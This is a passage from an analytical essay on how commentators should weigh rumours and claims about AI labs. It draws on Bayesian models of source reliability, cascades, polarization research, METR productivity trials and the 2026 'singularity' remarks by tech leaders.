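The disagreement can then spread to subjects on which Maya and Tom had agreed. Suppose the same account posts a rumor about a different lab, and both readers start at 50%. Maya should move to about 76% and Tom to about 62%.

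Tom trusts the account less only because it contradicted him, so if the breakthrough is real, he has lost trust in a source that was right. This is consistent with Bayes' rule because he has no other evidence about the account. He could judge it better by checking its old posts against what later happened, which might also bring his and Maya's views closer together.

### Sources that may be guessing

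The example is a softened version of a model by Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They had scientific instruments in mind, but the mathematics also applies to people. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the facts are.

Bovens and Hartmann also separate a hypothesis from its testable consequences. The hypothesis might be that a lab has made a breakthrough, and the consequence that its new model scored far above the trend on some test. A source who has seen the score can report only the score. They give an example where the consequence has a 75% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false, and the other starting probabilities are all 50%. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%.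 A perfectly reliable source would raise it only to 75%, because a high score doesn't prove a breakthrough.

A second report from the same account can make a breakthrough less likely, even when the reported event is one that a breakthrough would make more likely. Suppose an account has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, says yes to 90% of everything, true or not. It reports that a training run has finished, and then that the lab has placed a huge order for chips. Suppose also that each event has a 30% chance if there is a breakthrough and a 10% chance if there isn't. A reader who starts with a 50% probability of a breakthrough should go up to about 51.3% after the first report and back down to 50.6% after the second. The second report fits a breakthrough, but it fits an account that says yes to almost everything even better, so the reader should trust both reports less. The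 changes are tiny in this example, but most people would expect the second report to raise the probability further.

A second report is usually stronger evidence if it comes from a new source than if it comes from the same one. Bovens and Hartmann found an exception for a source that the reader barely trusts but that seldom confirms a claim. If such a source checks again and still confirms the claim, it is probably not guessing. Repeating an old post doesn't count, because the source may not have checked again.

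Under the model, a source's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true, which may be wrong for lab rumors. A lab with a real breakthrough might clamp down on leaks, so that only careless people talk. Or so many employees might know about it that good sources become easier to find.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was within six months. Their average answer was 32%. They then read that an economist was completely certain a crash was coming. Their belief in a crash rose and their trust in the economist fell, as Tom's did. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first one recovered. The participants then learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same theories. Belief and trust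 both fell, and they fell further when the school had a bad reputation. In another experiment, people adjusted for the shared background even when they didn't know whether the school was any good.

If commentators reason this way, they should trust a source less after it makes a claim they find implausible, and more once an independent source confirms the claim. They should also become less confident in the claim if they learn that the confirmations had a common origin. If a commentator learns this and stays just as confident, that is evidence against the model. But Madsen and colleagues told their participants about the shared school, while social media readers have to discover such links for themselves.

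### Counting one post three times

Suppose Tom sees the original post and then two accounts repeating it in their own words. Neither has any information of its own. The copies should change nothing, so his belief should stay at 0.22. If he takes them for three independent reports, he multiplies his odds by 2.57 three times instead of once:

*0.11 × 2.57 × 2.57 × 2.57 ≈ 1.89*

Odds of 1.89 correspond to a probability of about 0.65. Tom began as a skeptic but now thinks the breakthrough is more likely than not because of one post by an account he distrusts.

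His trust also changes. It fell to 0.26 after the original post, but it recovers to 0.36 with the first copy and 0.49 with the second, because others seem to confirm what the account said. Madsen and colleagues found the same pattern with the economists, except that here the confirmation isn't real.

In an intermediate case, three accounts might have separate contacts inside the lab but belong to the same circle of enthusiasts, so either all of them are careful or none are. Their reports then contain some new information, but doubts about one apply to the others. Tom should end up at about 0.50.

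Sensible readers can easily make this mistake. Someone who read Gizchina's story about OpenAI's dropped launch, and then the Reddit thread and newspaper report behind it, might have felt well informed, though only one of the three contained original reporting. Skeptics can make it too, if they are persuaded by ten posts calling a rumor fake that all rely on one person's guess.

### How reasonable people can move apart

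Maya and Tom moved in the same direction because they agreed on how probable the post was if the claim was true and if it was false. Two people who agree on those probabilities cannot move in opposite directions after reading the same report. But *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can move in opposite directions if they disagree about some third factor that affects the evidence. In one of its examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning, but they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

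The third factor could be how a lab usually responds to rumors. Suppose the lab declines to comment on this one. Maya is 80% sure that the lab denies false rumors and keeps quiet about true ones. Tom gives that a 20% chance and thinks the lab probably publicizes true rumors and ignores false ones. Say the lab stays silent with probability 0.9 when its habit calls for silence and 0.3 when it doesn't.

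For Maya, the probability of silence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the breakthrough is real and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.86. Tom's two probabilities are reversed, so his ratio is 0.54. Starting from their original priors, Maya's probability that the breakthrough is real rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and Tom's falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The same "no comment" has moved them further apart, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

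Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both became more convinced after reading the same two conflicting studies. Psychologists had treated this as a clear case of irrationality. Jern and colleagues suggest that each side may have thought that most experts were against it and that studies become unreliable when the experts are wrong. Someone who believes both things would take conflicting studies as a sign that the experts are wrong. In the paper's example, a supporter's belief rises from 0.80 to about 0.88 and an opponent's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

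They don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the result doesn't rule it out. Their theory also can't explain why, in some similar studies, only people with strong prior beliefs moved apart. When they chose probabilities at random for situations where divergence was possible, it occurred in 5% to 12% of trials. Reasonable polarization is therefore uncommon, but not extremely rare. Their own experiment partly supported the theory.

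Dorst raises a more basic objection in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. People can often predict which way their opinions will go. Someone who joins an online community of AI enthusiasts can guess that in a year they will be more enthusiastic. On the standard theory this can't be rational, because a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. If Tom expects next month's news to persuade him, he should be persuaded already. *Rational Polarization* makes the argument in full and names the account by Jern and colleagues among those it affects. It rejects the standard assumptions rather than concluding that predictable polarization is irrational.

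I find the rule behind the objection useful for judging commentators, whatever one makes of the larger dispute.

If a lab's silence makes Maya more confident, then statements from the lab must, on average, make her less confident. If the account had posted nothing, Tom should have lowered his estimate from 0.10 to about 0.07. A commentator who takes silence, denial and confirmation all as signs of a breakthrough breaks this rule, and so does a skeptic who dismisses every announcement as marketing and treats every silence as proof that there is nothing to announce.

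Jern and colleagues' theory also implies that commentators whose views diverge after a lab responds should already disagree about something specific, such as how the lab handles rumors. Researchers could test this by asking them about it beforehand. If the commentators gave the same answers and their views still diverged, biased reading would be a better explanation.

### Following the crowd

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people who avoid Tom's mistake of counting copies can still all end up wrong by watching one another. In an informational cascade, a person does best to ignore their own information and follow those who acted before them.

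Suppose commentators who care only about being right decide one after another whether to endorse or dismiss a rumor that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private hint, perhaps a remark from a friend at the lab, that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier commentators' decisions but not their hints.

1. The first commentator follows the hint and, say, endorses the rumor.
2. The second endorses it too if their hint is favorable. If it is unfavorable, the two hints cancel out and the second commentator tosses a coin.
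3. If both have endorsed the rumor, the third endorses it whatever their own hint. The first endorsement certainly came from a favorable hint and the second probably did, which outweighs one unfavorable hint.

The third endorsement therefore gives no information about the third commentator's hint. The fourth commentator has no more information than the third did and endorses the rumor too, as does everyone afterwards. The first two endorsements make the rumor about 75% likely to be true, and a thousand more don't change that. Cascades of dismissal start the same way. The crowd settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a commentator working alone. If the commentators could all see one another's hints, they would almost certainly get it right in the end.

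A cascade rests on little information, so a little more can break it. When each person's private hint is right 75% of the time, the crowd is right about 81% of the time after 1,000 people. An average of one public disclosure along the way, no more informative than a single hint, raises that to 86%, and ten disclosures raise it to 98%. A modest piece of public evidence from a lab could therefore do more good than many private conversations.

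*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews what makes cascades more or less likely. Having a slightly better-informed person go first can make matters worse, because everyone follows and nobody else reveals their own information. The judges of the ancient Jewish high court reduced this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. Overconfident people can help, because they act on their own information and others learn something from their decisions. Cascades also tend not to form when people can make finely graded choices. A commentator who lowers an estimate from 60% to 55% reveals some private doubt that they couldn't show by choosing whether to repost.

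Cascade theory predicts that commentators will agree quickly, keep contrary information to themselves, and change their minds together in response to modest news. If they resist good new evidence, something other than a cascade is probably keeping them from changing their minds. In a cascade, their confidence should stop growing after the first few endorsements, so commentators who become surer with every repost are mistaking copies for independent evidence, as Tom did.

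Real commentary also breaks several of the cascade model's assumptions. Commentators choose when to speak, explain their reasons, and often gain followers by agreeing with their audience or starting arguments. Rewards for agreement make a consensus harder to break than a cascade. The model can't explain why enthusiasts and skeptics who see the same posts keep disagreeing for years, although separate cascades could form if each group watched only its own members.

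### Distance from the research

The cascade model assumes that everyone's hint is equally good, whereas the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied people at different distances from a technology. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. In MacKenzie's work on nuclear missile guidance systems, people who managed or used the technology had more confidence in it than the people who developed it.

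The developers are uncertain because they know which tests went badly and which results depended on a judgment call. People at a middle distance are less uncertain because they are committed to the technology and mostly see finished results. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies, who are farther away, are also uncertain. The trough is named for the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance.

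At an AI lab, the people closest to a claim would be the researchers who trained and tested the model. Executives, investors, partner companies and well-connected commentators would be at a middle distance. If MacKenzie is right, they will state a rumor more firmly than the researchers would. Anthropic staff's early claims about Mythos Preview's research, which shrank when the company checked them, fit this prediction. But the claims come from one company, and the people who made them were insiders.

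In Anthropic's survey, far more of the staff than of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This doesn't necessarily contradict MacKenzie, because the survey measured how many people expected the discovery, not how sure each person was. "Staff" also includes people at very different distances from the research. A better test would be to ask researchers, salespeople, investors and journalists how probable they think the same claim is, and how much new evidence would change their estimate. If certainty rose steadily with closeness to the research, that would be evidence against MacKenzie's certainty trough.

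Even if the trough exists, it doesn't show who is right. Researchers may worry about flaws that turn out not to matter, and an investor who has watched many products launch may judge the next one better than they do. The idea mainly gives readers a reason to ask whether a confident commentator has seen the tests or only heard about the results.

### Promises and the critics who repeat them

Some people also need others to believe a claim before anyone can prove it. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises about the future give many scientific and technical ventures their momentum. These promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody has shown that the product is useful.

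A lab that promises a much more capable model can raise money for chips. Power companies may then plan for its data centers, researchers may join, and rivals may feel they need a similar project. Each of these groups now has a reason to repeat the promise, and their help makes it more likely to come true, so a self-interested promise can still turn out to be accurate. It can also fail. Brown describes biotechnology researchers as buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment.

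In Bayes' rule, self-interest pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1. Suppose a lab would hint at a breakthrough with probability 0.9 if it had one and 0.6 if it didn't, because it needs investors either way. The ratio is then 1.5, so Tom should raise his probability of a breakthrough from 0.10 to about 0.14. If a false hint would seriously harm the lab, it would hint less often without a breakthrough, and the same hint would be stronger evidence.

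This theory predicts that bold claims will cluster around fundraising, recruitment and fights over regulation, and that people who have invested in a promise will defend it longest. The theory would be less plausible if labs made equally bold claims when they needed nothing, or regularly kept good news quiet while raising money. It also applies to skeptics, since a rival company, a short seller or an author with a book about a coming AI crash gains when people believe a particular prediction.

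Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, adds that critics can spread hype while attacking it. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomes most of the growing body of writing about technology's problems but objects to "criti-hype", Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts the sellers' account of how powerful a technology is and calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Critics who warn that Meta can control people's minds are repeating, as an accusation, roughly what Meta would like advertisers and investors to believe.

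Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel, suggesting that people who warn that AI will ruin us all may have something to sell. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later argued, in 2024, that many critics study the latest hyped technologies, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect things that are already doing harm.

If Vinsel is right, alarmed critics will take their facts from the same press releases and leaks as enthusiasts. This makes it especially easy to mistake a repeated claim for new evidence. When a lab and its fiercest critic both say that a secret model is astonishingly powerful, they seem like independent sources because they agree on little else. If the critic got the claim from the lab, Tom should stay at 0.22, but he will go to 0.42 if he counts the critic separately.

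But the argument can't show that a particular warning is false. Someone who dismissed worries about AI's mathematical ability as criti-hype in 2022 would have looked wrong after the 2025 Olympiad. A critic who has tested a model, or has separate sources inside the lab, adds evidence even if the conclusion suits the lab's marketing. Vinsel's view would be weaker if such critics turned out to be common, or if alarmed criticism turned out to make audiences and investors less impressed by a technology.

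## Experiments on belief and self-assessment

In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty seemed to move further apart after reading the same evidence, and Jern and colleagues tried to explain why. Later experimenters randomly gave people different evidence and found that the two sides usually move in the same direction. These findings matter for arguments about AI labs because enthusiasts and skeptics read the same announcements and often seem to come away surer of what they already thought. A trial with software developers raises a separate doubt about whether people who use AI every day can tell how much it helps them.

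### Opposite verdicts on the same evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 48 undergraduates, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies. In one, the death penalty appeared to deter murder, and in the other it didn't. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about the methods, with criticisms and replies, and rated the quality of the research.

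On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence for one's own view easily and looking hard for faults in evidence against it. By the end, supporters said they had become more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less so.

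The details of the studies seem to have caused the two groups to diverge. When the students had seen only a result, both groups shifted in the same direction. Once they had read the criticisms, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had left them more in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said that the study supporting deterrence had left them more opposed. A long system card may also let readers strengthen the views they already hold, since skeptics can focus on its caveats and enthusiasts on its high scores.

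The evidence for polarization is weaker than the evidence for biased ratings. Every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. Lord and colleagues also relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, and students may have answered by restating which side they were on.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, recorded people's opinions, randomly assigned them different evidence, and then asked for their opinions again. The table compares people who saw only evidence for a position with people who saw only evidence against it. "Supporters" and "opponents" are people who already supported or opposed gun control, a higher minimum wage or the death penalty.

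| Opinion measured | Participants | Difference among supporters | Difference among opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting stricter gun laws | 2,122 | +8 points | +5 points |
| Preferred federal minimum wage | 1,170 | +$3.10 | +$1.30 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | 683 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

All the differences are positive, so both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. This parallel updating doesn't bring them closer, because if both sides move by one point, they are as far apart as before.

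The five-point difference among opponents of gun control could be chance, and the evidence had no detectable effect on anyone's views across a broader index of gun policies. Guess and Coppock ran that survey within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when most Americans had probably heard the arguments already. But across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 estimates were in the same direction as the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In the experiments on wages and the death penalty, the effects shrank but lasted at least ten days.

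Guess and Coppock attribute their disagreement with the 1979 result mainly to that study's lack of a comparison group. In their death penalty experiment, 118 people read one study on each side, as the 1979 students had, and their reports of how their own views had changed showed the same polarization, but stronger. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had also found polarization in such self-reports. Comparing the 118 people's opinions before and after gave a different result, but neither measure can isolate the effect of the evidence, because everyone read the same mix. When Guess and Coppock compared randomly chosen groups that had read different evidence, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they read, on either measure. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. This is consistent with Guess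 and Coppock's average results, since an average can hide a few people who move the other way.

The biased ratings did reappear, at nearly their original size. So people can rate a study lower for disagreeing with them and still move slightly toward its conclusion. Tom did much the same when he trusted the account less but believed its rumor a little more. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even when people do polarize, an unbiased evaluation of the evidence could be the cause.

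Comparing a commentator's dated estimates from before and after an announcement is a first step in judging whether they respond to evidence, though other news may also have changed the estimates. The commentator's contempt for the announcement and statements like "this has made me even more skeptical" are poor guides.

### Familiar headlines

Repetition can make a claim more believable without adding any evidence. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) showed people fabricated headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. A single viewing led people to rate the headlines as more accurate later, and the effect was still there after a week. It also occurred with headlines labeled as disputed by fact-checkers.

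Tom made a different mistake when he counted one post as three reports, and he could have corrected it by tracing them to their origin. Pennycook and colleagues' participants had no second report to trace, and the headline felt familiar to them. A careful reader could trace every repost to one anonymous account, correctly decide that the copies add no evidence, and still find the rumor more plausible than on first hearing it.

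Flynn and Li report in *Prior exposure to misinformation increases its perceived accuracy* that repetition didn't make entirely implausible claims seem more accurate. That exception gives little protection against rumors about AI labs. Labs do finish training runs and hold back strong models, so a false report that one has done so sounds plausible. Whether "the singularity has begun" is entirely implausible probably depends on the reader.

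Skeptics can spread a rumor this way too, since quoting a post to mock it shows it to their followers again. Repetition should also make "AI has hit a wall" easier to believe, because nothing about the effect favors hype. But the experiments used news headlines, and someone who has followed AI labs closely for years may respond differently.

### Experiments with AI news

Few researchers seem to have run the most relevant kind of experiment, in which people report their beliefs before and after seeing news, demonstrations or forecasts about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a partial example. It surveyed people with at least a year of relevant work in machine learning or a master's-level understanding of it. They rated their agreement with statements about AI and its risks, read a short text, and rated the statements again. None of the texts changed their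 answers significantly.

Many of the AI experts had probably met the arguments before, and a familiar argument shouldn't change their minds again, so the non-significant result doesn't show that they are stubborn. The evidence on gun control may have had little effect for the same reason. The experts' views may also have changed too little for the survey to detect. The texts didn't report a new result, so the experiment doesn't show how the same experts would react to one.

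A better experiment would randomly assign people to read a lab's announcement, the same announcement with an outside check attached, or an unrelated article. They would estimate the probability that a specific claim was true before reading, after reading, and again three months later. By then some of the claims would have proved true or false, so the researchers could test whether the announcement had made people's estimates more accurate as well as leaving them more impressed.

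### The developers who felt faster

People who work with a technology every day should know how good it is, and according to MacKenzie's certainty trough, they also know its flaws. In early 2025, METR tested part of this idea by checking whether experienced programmers could tell if AI was saving them time.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

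| | Effect of AI on time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Recorded times | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers logged their own hours for each task, and these logs contradicted their overall impression. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to the effect of AI on their work, not a general weakness in estimating.

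This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them, which may account for the extra time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

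The slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the result on the assumption that repeated trials would vary as much as they do in medicine and economics. It estimates that a new trial could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no improvement in AI. The developers' misjudgment is better established, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their belief that they had saved 20% was wrong by 22 points.

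The developers' estimates were at least closer to the truth than those of the experts, some of whom worked at leading AI labs. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. I think this weakly supports the idea that distance from the work makes people overconfident. Being closer to the work reduced the error, but the developers still didn't know whether AI was helping or hurting.

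### METR's results with newer tools

The tools in that trial are now several generations old, so its 19% figure is almost no evidence about current AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the second trial had not gone well.

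For the returning developers, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI had probably begun to speed these developers up, and by more than it estimated, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

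If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, a trial can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but does nothing for the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI cuts the remaining total from 70 hours to 60, and the researchers find a saving of only 14%.

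For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher examined records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated speedup on the tasks they gave it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was much lower.

One reason is that people take on different work when they have AI. A researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work without AI, and the other 10 hours using AI to build ten charting tools that would each take 10 hours by hand. The week's output would take 130 hours by hand, so the researcher can truthfully report working more than three times as fast. But if each tool is worth only as much as two hours of the usual work, the week's output is worth 50 hours of usual work, a gain of 25%.

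Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both quantities. The median answer for speed was three times. For the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For March 2025, during the first trial, the median estimate was 1.3 times. The respondents were not the trial's participants and did different work, so they may have been right, but the trial gives some reason to doubt their estimate. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on more than one measure of value. METR could see the resulting work in only two of those cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains.

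METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly toward thinking this made their estimates more accurate. It could also have made them overcorrect, or their work may suit AI less well. If METR is right, knowing how wrong people had been before improved accuracy more than hours spent using the tools did.

The same problem affects the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff estimated in a poll of 130 people. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count the time their AI-assisted work would have taken by hand, including work they would never have done without AI. The staff could answer honestly and still give a figure far above AI's contribution to the company's research.

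Programmers can be right that AI helps them write code faster and still overestimate how much more software their firm produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that began using AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

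Impressions can also fall while the tools improve. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. AI coding tools surely didn't get that much worse. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI, or forgotten how long the work used to take. A different mix of respondents could also explain the drop. I wouldn't use either percentage to judge how good the models were.

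METR has since tried giving all participants the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. To assess a whole lab, METR used internal performance data as well as staff impressions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as Lorica describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

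### Commentators with an audience

Unlike an archive of posts, a short experiment can show that a piece of evidence or a repeated headline changed people's answers, because chance decides who sees it. But Guess and Coppock's participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, since no followers were watching and nobody would quote their old answers back at them.

Participants also had to look at whatever the experimenters gave them, whereas commentators choose what to read. An enthusiast may never open the outside evaluation that would have lowered their estimate. Guess and Coppock raise this possibility. They also speculate that evidence could drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, as happens in some arguments about AI.

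A commentator who updates normally can still look immovable. If Tom had a large following, he could go from 10% to 22% on a rumor and still post that it was probably false. Maya, going from 70% to 86%, would post that it was probably true, perhaps with more confidence than before. Their followers would see two people sticking to their positions, although both had moved toward believing the rumor. Public posts tend to show which side of 50% a person is on, and most single pieces of evidence don't change that.

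An audience could make a commentator more or less accurate. Followers who check past predictions give the commentator a reason to be careful, while those who want good or bad news about AI reward the commentator for supplying it. Researchers could study this by asking commentators for private probabilities shortly before major releases, paying them for accuracy, and comparing the answers with what they posted that week. If the private probabilities changed but the posts didn't, the audience would be a better explanation for the unchanged posts than stubbornness.

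## How commentary spread rumors and the singularity claim in 2026

Commentators on AI labs often hear rumors from one another. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how this happens on X, where most of them talk. The claim that the singularity has begun came from public statements rather than leaks. The heads of three AI companies said something like it, and its meaning changed as news outlets explained it to their readers.

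### The reposting chain

According to Axios, a rumor might start with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers that Axios calls a reliable leaker. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000 followers, is the quickest to pass it on. A writer, investor or chief executive may then speculate about Isenberg's post, and the rumors and theories spread from there. AI news accounts sometimes repeat them with siren emojis.

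Only the first post has to contain any information from a lab, and followers can't see who supplied it. Isenberg passes the rumor to an audience almost four times as large, including people who have never heard of leo and don't know how often leo has been right. The investor adds an interpretation, which can do the most damage because a guess from somebody well connected looks like a second source. By the time the sirens appear, a reader can hardly tell what was leaked from what was guessed.

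For example, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2, and news accounts soon shared the theory with siren emojis. Another rumor that week, that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1, had the correct name. A chain of rumors can also start without a leak. After an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, people began guessing when Astra would come out, and some used numerology.

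Some accounts do add evidence. Tibor Blaho, who has 39,400 followers, finds unreleased features by reverse engineering software. Unlike a repost by Chubby, a report from Blaho can therefore confirm one from leo.

Accounts also have little reason to check a rumor before posting it. Suppose an account gains 500 followers by being early with a true rumor and loses 50 by being early with a false one. If it waits to check, somebody else posts first and it gains nothing. The account therefore gains followers on average by immediately posting any rumor with more than a 9% chance of being true (50 ÷ 550). These numbers are invented, but any account that gains more from a true rumor than it loses from a false one has a reason to post some rumors it thinks are probably false. A leaker known for being right has more to lose, so the first post in a chain may well be more careful than the fourth.

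### What Musk, Hassabis and Altman said

According to SmarterX, a Google engineer wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had generated in an hour what a Google team built the year before. David Holz, founder of the image company Midjourney, then wrote that he had done more personal coding over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI lab xAI, replied to Holz, "We have entered the singularity." A few weeks later, Musk made a more modest claim in response to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents: "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

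Electrek (2026) pointed out that Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at any intellectual task. Musk's record is a good reason to discount his dates, but it doesn't help much in judging the January post, which makes no testable prediction.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on May 19 by telling the audience they were at "the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis and colleagues had debated the line beforehand. In an interview a few hours later, Hassabis said that the singularity "means the era that we're in" and described AI agents starting to work and AI speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He was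 clearly describing a gradual change, though the metaphor doesn't quite fit his definition, because foothills come before the mountain and he defined the singularity as the present era.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the word "singularity" in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which placed humanity past the event horizon, the point of no return around a black hole. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement. On July 25, 2026, the podcast *Relentless* published the interview that caused most of the fuss. Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman used a different preposition in December.

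| Date | Speaker | Where we are |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Past the event horizon |
| Early January 2026 | Musk | "We have entered the singularity" |
| Around the end of January | Musk | "Just the very early stages" |
| May 19 | Hassabis | "The foothills of the singularity" |
| July 25 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" |
| Late July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
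| December 6 | Altman | "On the eve of the singularity" |

Altman's statements make more sense if he uses "singularity" loosely for a period of very fast progress. If the word meant a line that humanity crosses once, he would have put us beyond it, then in it, then still short of it. In the December interview, he was not very confident that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without harm to people, and he wanted limits on it. This supports the looser reading, since it suggests that in July he presumably didn't think OpenAI had already started full RSI.

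Altman doesn't always encourage such talk. When rumors spread in January 2025 that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, he told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

### How fast progress became a threshold

Reporters covering the July interview had to explain "singularity" to people unfamiliar with the word, and Altman hadn't defined it. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) opens with Altman's claim that AI has reached "a long-sought threshold in which the technology can improve itself", but none of the remarks it quotes mention a threshold or self-improvement. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* defines the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes increasingly difficult to control, and reports that Altman declared this moment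 had come. Later, the article explains that Altman meant we are moving into it gradually.

Both outlets seem to have reasoned that because Altman says we are in the singularity, and the singularity is the point where AI overtakes us or improves itself, Altman is saying that AI has reached that point. The conclusion doesn't follow if Altman means something else by "singularity", even if the outlets' definition is the usual one.

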